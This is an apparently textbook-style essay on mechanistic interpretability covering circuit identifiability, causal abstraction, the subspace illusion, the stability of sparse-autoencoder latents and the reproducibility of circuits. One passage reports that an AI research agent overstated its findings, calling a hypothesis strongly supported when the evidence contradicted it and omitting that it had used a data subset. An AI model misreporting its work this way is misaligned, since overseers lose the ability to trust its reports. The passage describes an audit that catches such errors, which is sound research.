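In a toy network, the input $x$ is either +1 or −1. Two pathways, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs the sign of A + B. If we ablate either pathway by setting it to zero, the other still gives the right answer every time. "The circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" therefore both have a faithfulness of 100%, and neither circuit contains anything we could remove. An automated search that discards components one at a time, whenever the network can do without them, will report whichever pathway it tests second.

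Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

If two parameter values produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. In the invented network, faithfulness and minimality don't identify a single circuit. Testing for necessity helps, because ablating A or B alone changes nothing and only ablating both makes the network fail.

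Identifiability thus depends on which experiments researchers can run. Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

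They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. There can be so many because the same neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so that it is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four possible cases. The neuron is an OR gate with a threshold of 0.5 and an AND gate with a threshold of 1.5.

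They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching for neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

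These counts are high partly because XOR is an easy task, with only four cases to get right, apart from some noise added to the inputs. The search also did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only by connections that hardly matter. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But the circuit-first search undercounted because it ignored gates spread over several neurons.

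Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger models.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The algorithm-first search is an example of causal abstraction, which tests whether a network responds to interventions the way a proposed algorithm does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to prevent explanations unrelated to a model's internals.

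For indirect object identification (IOI), the algorithm could have one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name occurs twice. The algorithm then outputs the other name. To test it, the researcher picks a base sentence that repeats the second name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and a source sentence that repeats the first, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a book to".

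The researcher runs the algorithm on the base sentence but sets the variable to its value from the source. The algorithm now treats the first name as the repeated one and outputs "John". The researcher then runs the network on the base sentence, patching in the activations thought to encode the variable from the source run. If the network also outputs "John", the algorithm's prediction was right. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of sentence pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

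A variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that re-expresses the activation $h$ in new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the variable. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}), \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

In the most common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), $\phi$ is a rotation that researchers train by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

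### Alignment maps that fit anything

Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions and with no linearity requirement, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some $\phi$ aligns the two perfectly.

Two of the assumptions matter most. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must have some activation that leads to it. The map can then act as a lookup table. Because the activation identifies the input, $\phi$ can compute whatever variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, so the network only has to preserve information.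 The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs form a countable set, that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the variables, and that it solves the task. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable, although they acknowledge settings where one of the main two fails.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train one. On IOI, a flexible nonlinear map reached 100% IIA in randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. The largest model began to learn IOI around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint. A linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training.

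That contrast is the best argument for restricting the maps, since a score that is the same before and after training is no evidence of what the model learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. A linear search could also miss concepts that networks encode nonlinearly, and evidence for such concepts is growing. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem they trace to the debate about powerful probes. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear.

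In one extra experiment, the nonlinear map failed to generalize and IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. This suggests that anyone who uses a flexible map should test it on new names. They should also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights.

### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can mislead in another way. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, the swap simplifies to

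$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as if $v$ held the variable, even though the network normally uses a different direction. The paper's toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third value carries the signal. The first also varies with the input, but it can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

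Now suppose we patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no $h_3$ component. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. This happens because $v$ lies halfway between the disconnected direction and the dormant one. The two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, so patching along $v$ also moves the activation along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

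Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, in the layer 8 MLP block. This block lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in IOI. Its second matrix converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in these activations for the position of the names, then removed the part that lay in those dimensions. For comparison, they took a direction in the residual stream and removed the part that doesn't affect the Name Mover Heads' queries.

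| What they patched | Average drop in logit difference | Answers that changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole block had no useful effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend that researchers search for directions in the residual stream, because every update at a token position passes through it, and run checks like these on any direction they find.

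In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object that an intervention that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. The logit difference can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% drop in logit difference is large for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

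Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good explanations. The connected part of $h_3$ in the toy network is the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the test patches along the whole line on which the vector lies, so they needed to rescale the vector to length 1 first, which gives an output of 5. The toy network doesn't show that the test works either. Its output is a single number, so only one line in the hidden layer affects it, and the illusory direction therefore passes the rescaled test too.

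Wu and colleagues' broader objection doesn't depend on this calculation. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about a network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. But they also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is poor evidence of anything the block learned. The two groups' measurements are close, and Wu and colleagues also got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

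### Three explanations of one small network

Rival explanations also arise when separate groups study the same network. The contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues cite were about networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and must output the result of applying one after the other.

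*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded from four lines of evidence that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and converts the result back into a permutation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2023) recreated the setup and found a different algorithm. Almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each shared by a family of permutations called a coset, such as all those that put object 4 in first place. In this account, neurons narrow down which object ends up in which position, and 25 such facts are enough to identify any permutation of five objects. Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal experiments, and wrote that it took extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations differed.

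In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that each of the two earlier papers had only partly described. The networks do contain the matrices, which shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. For five objects, a typical set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A permutation's contribution to a neuron depends only on where it sends one of these vectors. All permutations that send that vector to the same place form a coset and contribute the same value.

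Wu and colleagues then tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program can't overstate the accuracy even if the explanation is wrong, but a good explanation should let it reach a high minimum faster than trying every input. With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five objects. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The lower guarantees for the other 55% of networks could mean that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof method sets the minimum too low.

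Lan and colleagues blame inconsistent methods for the fact that nobody could compare the first two papers directly.

### Explanations as estimates

In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify three things: a distribution $\mu$ over the causal questions they want answered, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation is the one with the lowest expected error,

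$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathcal{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

where $q(\mathcal{C})$ is the network's actual response to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the response that explanation $e$ predicts. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

The two-pathway network shows how the choice of questions matters. Here the allowed explanations are "only A matters", "only B matters" and "either is enough", and the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

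| Question: does the network still work after we ablate… | Only A matters | Only B matters | Either is enough | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| both? | No | No | No | No |

A researcher who ablates only B, the usual faithfulness test for circuit A, can't distinguish the first explanation from the third. If the researcher ablates each pathway separately, the model will make no errors in either test only if the third explanation is correct.

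More varied questions distinguish between more explanations, but answering them takes more experiments. A larger class of explanations is more likely to contain a good one, but also several that fit equally well. When several do, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, much as they would report a confidence interval for a clinical trial. The framework is still preliminary. It doesn't tell researchers which questions to ask, and nobody can list every explanation in the class for a large model.

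### One mechanism or several descriptions

Some researchers want to find the one algorithm a network really runs. Others think an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network well enough for some purpose. The dead salmon paper takes the second position and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. But once researchers have fixed the questions, the class of candidate explanations and the error measure, there is a fact about which explanation is best.

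Physics offers some support for tolerating rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They leave open whether interpretability needs unique explanations, but doubt that choosing the simplest one would be enough if it does, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more node.

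The case for accepting two rival explanations is strongest when they predict the same result for every possible experiment, because choosing between them then makes no difference. But most rival explanations in interpretability agree only on the experiments people have already run. If two explanations of refusal make different predictions about a new jailbreak, a developer needs to know which is right.

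### Finding an experiment on which rivals disagree

Before running an experiment, researchers can work out what each rival explanation predicts and keep only the cases where the predictions differ. Suppose two researchers disagree about one neuron in a network that computes the XOR of $a$ and $b$. The first thinks the neuron computes "$a$ or $b$", and that the network combines this with "not both". The second thinks it computes "$a$ and not $b$", and that the network outputs 1 if this or "$b$ and not $a$" is true. Both algorithms give the right answer on all four inputs, so the network's outputs on ordinary runs can't distinguish them.

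An interchange intervention can rule out rival explanations if the researchers choose the inputs well. They copy a neuron's activation from a source run into a base run and leave the rest of the base run unchanged.

| Base input $(a, b)$ | Source input $(a, b)$ | Output if the neuron is "$a$ or $b$" | Output if the neuron is "$a$ and not $b$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
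| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The first pair can't settle the disagreement, but each of the others could. The two explanations agree on 10 of the 16 possible pairs. If the first researcher is right, the second's explanation will have an IIA of 100% on those 10 pairs, 0% on the six where they disagree, and 62.5% on all 16. An average over randomly chosen pairs could therefore make the wrong explanation look partly right.

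When rival explanations assign the computation to different neurons, each may pass every swap at its own location, so researchers need another kind of experiment. They can swap the earlier set of neurons while holding the later set at its original values. If the output changes, some information is bypassing the later set, so an explanation based on that set alone is incomplete. If the output stays the same, the two explanations may describe successive stages of one computation.

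## Repeating the result across seeds, prompts, tasks and models

Most interpretability experiments are run once, with one fitted tool, one set of prompts and one model. Even an experiment that separates two rival explanations could give a different result if repeated. Researchers can repeat it with new seeds, prompts, tasks or models, and each kind of repetition supports a different claim.

| What the researcher repeats | What changes | Claim that a matching result supports |
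|---|---|---|
| The code | Only who runs it | The stated procedure produces the reported numbers |
| The fitting of the tool | The tool's seed, or the sample it learns from | The finding reflects the model's activations, not an accident of fitting |
| The test, on new prompts or tasks | Wording, examples or task | The finding covers the task, not only the original dataset |
| The study, on independently trained models | The model's training seed, data or design | The finding covers a kind of model, not one set of weights |

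A result that passes the test in one row may still fail those in the rows below it. For example, a latent could reappear in every SAE trained on GPT-2 small but be absent from every other model.

### Rerunning the code

In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built an AI agent that audits interpretability studies by running their code. They tried it on 30 pieces of research: ten attempts by an AI research agent to reproduce established results, ten pieces of an agent's work on open questions (such as which circuits relate to sarcasm), and ten code repositories by human researchers.

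The auditing agent used yes-or-no checklists to assess three qualities. For coherence, it checked whether the conclusions followed from the results and whether the code matched the stated plan. For reproducibility, it checked whether the code ran and whether a fresh run, without access to the original report, gave the same results. For generalizability, it tested the finding on a new model, new data or a related task. It did every evaluation three times, and an item passed only if it passed all three.

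Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The problems were less serious than these figures suggest, because a missing software package or a bug that the research agent fixed a few lines later counted as a failure. Other failures affected the findings. One report on how a model predicts acronyms gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the fresh run gave 0.72. The report didn't mention that the original code had used only the first 20 examples. In an attempt to reproduce the IOI circuit, the research agent called its hypothesis strongly supported although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments that its paper reported.

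Three of the researchers also did the checks by hand, one person per project, and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and 51 others. Some of the 51 are debatable, since many disagreements concerned a checklist item on redundant code. The 20 problems the agent missed included a neuron's score that came from a single translation task, although the report presented it as an average over all tasks. When the agent could read the files but not run them, or could read only the report, its agreement with the human judgments fell from over 80% to about 45%.

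A successful rerun is limited evidence. Running the acronym code unchanged would have given 0.66 again, because the code would have picked the same 20 examples.

### Matching latents between two autoencoders

SAE training starts from random weights, so a new seed gives a new dictionary of latents. The latents come in no particular order, and researchers have to work out which ones correspond before they can compare two dictionaries. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity,

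$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}$$

which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for most unrelated ones.

The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, but several latents can then have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0, so the Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

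In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the matching algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions of each pair of SAEs. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

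Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One, described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the second SAE was only 0.10. A high automated interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a latent would appear again with a new seed, and a single SAE probably misses many latents that people would find meaningful.

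### Why dictionary size matters

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, got a very different result with an SAE of only 15 latents. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote, and used the SAE to sort the sentences into types of reasoning step. When they trained the SAE with five seeds, an average of 93.3% of latents (14 of 15) had a match with similarity above 0.7, and the mean similarity was 0.886.

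Their matching rule was less strict than Paulo and Belrose's, because it didn't require the encoder and decoder to agree. But Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew, with everything else held fixed. This makes sense because an SAE with 15 latents has to use them on the largest differences in the data, which are the same for every seed. A dictionary of 131,000 latents can divide the same activations in many ways that reconstruct them about equally well. The small SAE's stability suggests that its 15 categories are a repeatable way to sort the sentences, but it doesn't show that the model has 15 types of reasoning step, because the researchers chose that number.

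Changing the dictionary size is a useful form of repetition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent was novel because it carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new latent duplicated it, so they replaced the similar latents in the smaller SAE with the new one.

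Leask and colleagues found both kinds of latent at every increase in size they examined. The novel ones show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. But some latents in the larger SAEs combined several latents from a smaller one, so the larger SAEs weren't simply better. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with three colors and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any colored shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so it favors the nine combinations even though the six simpler latents are the more basic units. In GPT-2 small, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". The researchers recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

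### Stability compared with chance

Stability scores need a null model too. In a space of 768 dimensions, two dictionaries of 32,768 random directions would have an average nearest-neighbor similarity of about 0.15, so a score of 0.15 would show no agreement beyond chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares each stability measure with its value for random dictionaries. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to level off while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made decoder directions more similar across seeds, but agreement on when latents were active lagged behind. A flat reconstruction curve is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is reproducible across seeds.

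Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on both the trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialized copy. Descriptions of the random network's latents could still get high detection scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia. But few of those latents reappeared across seeds, while a large share of the trained network's did, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that the automated score did not.

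### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a latent of similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but it comes from a different model, a smaller dictionary and a rule that uses only the decoder. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. With more training, the unstable share fell, then leveled off at around 8%.

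The unstable latents were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. The unstable latents were also more likely to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

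A latent can fail to reappear even if the SAE has found the same information again. Suppose one SAE learns three directions at right angles, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

These are also at right angles to each other and span the same three dimensions, but no similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67. All three latents therefore count as unstable at a threshold of 0.7.

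Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for much of the variation among another's. They also tested artificial data in which they had placed 20 of 100 features in a shared plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the rest nearly always did. However, the subspace in GPT-2 is large enough that some overlap would occur by chance. The effective dimension of the unstable latents was about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. They don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent, but when it does, a claim about the subspace can be sound even if a claim about one latent isn't.

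### Circuits found from resampled prompts

Circuit-finding methods such as EAP-IG average their scores over a finite sample of prompts, so their results can depend on the sample even though the methods have no random starting weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the sample matters in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, each built by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts were repeated and others left out. They then compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

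The average index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. On average, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Méloux and colleagues traced part of the variation to the model itself. When they measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The circuit also depended on the method's settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the greater-than task, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and replaced activations gave a circuit of 10 edges instead of 28, with only about three in common. The two circuits had nearly the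 same error (0.20 and 0.19), so neither was clearly better. The researchers caution that such instability doesn't prove the circuit is unidentifiable, because more data or a better approximation might reduce it.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, did reduce it with a better approximation. EAP-IG changes the corrupted input into the normal one in $K$ small steps and gives the gradient $g_k$ at each step equal weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation $a$ moved in that step:

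$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first step, where the gradient is 5, and rises to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 3 and CEAP gives 1, because EAP-IG counts the gradient from the first step even though the activation didn't change there. Across repeated samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful.

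A result can be stable even when the circuit's edges are not. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, from circuits of SAE latents. Resampling the examples produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, but vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97. Each vector averages over many latents, so changing which edges enter the circuit has little effect on it. This stability supports claims about what the vector does, but not about any particular edge.

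Circuits can also be very stable when only the method's random seed changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 seeds on a set of image classes. Each run combined 1,000 random deletions, so a new seed could change little.

### New wording and new versions of a task

Wu and colleagues found that a reworded prompt can activate a different circuit. In GPT-2 small, they identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Templates also mattered for IOI and the greater-than task. Méloux and colleagues got a Jaccard index of 0.80 after paraphrasing prompts, but they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. The apparent conflict may also arise because their paraphrases stayed closer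 to the original sentences than a new template would.

The largest test of this kind comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the difficulty or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. For example, one IOI variant had three people instead of two. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. When a circuit from variant $i$ runs on variant $j$, its shortfall is

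$$\text{faithfulness of } j\text{'s own circuit on } j \;-\; \text{faithfulness of } i\text{'s circuit on } j$$

A shortfall counted as a failure only if it was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. There were 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
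| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in fewer than a third of the pairs. But 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding, in which the model reads where several objects are and then says what a given box contains, so the overall result mostly reflects that task. Faithfulness there could drop sharply. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for sequence completion transferred every time, so a change of wording doesn't always mean the model uses a different mechanism.

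Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Finding out whether a circuit works on a new variant therefore requires testing it on that variant.

Rai and colleagues also showed that high faithfulness on a mixed dataset can hide separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. When they mixed the two tasks in equal parts, EAP-IG returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. In this circuit, 28% of the edges were in both original circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit.

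Their remedy is to group prompts by which edges matter for each, then find one circuit per group. For the seven pairs that transferred neither way, this put the two variants in different groups, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced such a split in two cases. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Researchers can always test a circuit on each template separately, without a grouping method.

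### Independently trained models

A new training seed changes the starting weights of the language model itself. Attention heads have no fixed roles at the start of training, so even if two seeds learn the same mechanism, head 5 of layer 3 need not do the same job in both. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which the mechanisms of two models might correspond:

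| Axis | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It corresponds to a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations |

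Trott considers a match on the functional axis the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Matches on the other axes make that claim more specific and can strengthen the case for it.

Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly all of these models. Their positions were less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Claims about when these heads form therefore generalize better than claims about where they form. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, so the study doesn't show that they play the same role in the models' predictions.

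The components of a circuit can also change within a single training run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a study that followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and tended to recur in models of different sizes.

Such studies are hard to do because few developers release more than one seed of a model. Trott concedes this and adds that the available models aren't a representative sample, since developers built them for particular commercial or research purposes. Researchers can still use Pythia and the open model OLMo 2, and Trott argues that the question's difficulty doesn't make it less important. Trott also argues that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of their results, even if automated tools soon make it easy to study each new model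 directly.

Until models trained from other seeds are available, a study of one released model can support a claim only about that model. Fine-tuned versions of it add little evidence, because they start from the same trained weights.

### Why 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 models

Suppose a researcher measures a circuit's faithfulness on 1,000 prompts in one model and reports a small standard error. The error estimates how much the average would change with 1,000 other prompts in the same model, but not how much it would change in another model, because all 1,000 results depend on the same weights. Treating those results as if they came from 1,000 models is what biologists call pseudoreplication, the same mistake as counting 1,000 cells from one mouse as 1,000 mice.

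With $M$ independently trained models and $N$ different prompts for each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{MN}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation between models and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation between prompts within a model. Suppose these are 10 and 40 percentage points. With one model and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 10.1 points, although the prompts alone would suggest 1.3. A million prompts would lower it only to 10.0. Ten models with 100 prompts each would lower it to 3.4 for the same number of runs. A researcher with one model can't even estimate $\sigma_{\text{model}}$, so the honest course is to limit the claim to that model.

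When only a few seeds are tested, a mechanism that appears in all of them may also be absent from many others. If it appears in nine seeds out of nine, the 95% upper bound on the share of seeds without it is $1 - 0.05^{1/9}$, or 28%. Comparing five SAEs trained with different seeds gives ten pairs, but each SAE is in four of them, so the ten similarities aren't independent results.

A report should give the number of units and the spread at each level. With invented figures, it might read: "We studied nine training seeds of Pythia-160M and trained five SAEs on each. The latent reappeared in at least four of the five SAEs in seven of the nine models. In those seven, ablating it lowered accuracy by 12 points on average, with a range of 6 to 19 between models and 3 to 24 between templates." A single average over all prompts, SAEs and models would hide the two models where the latent reappeared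 in fewer SAEs.

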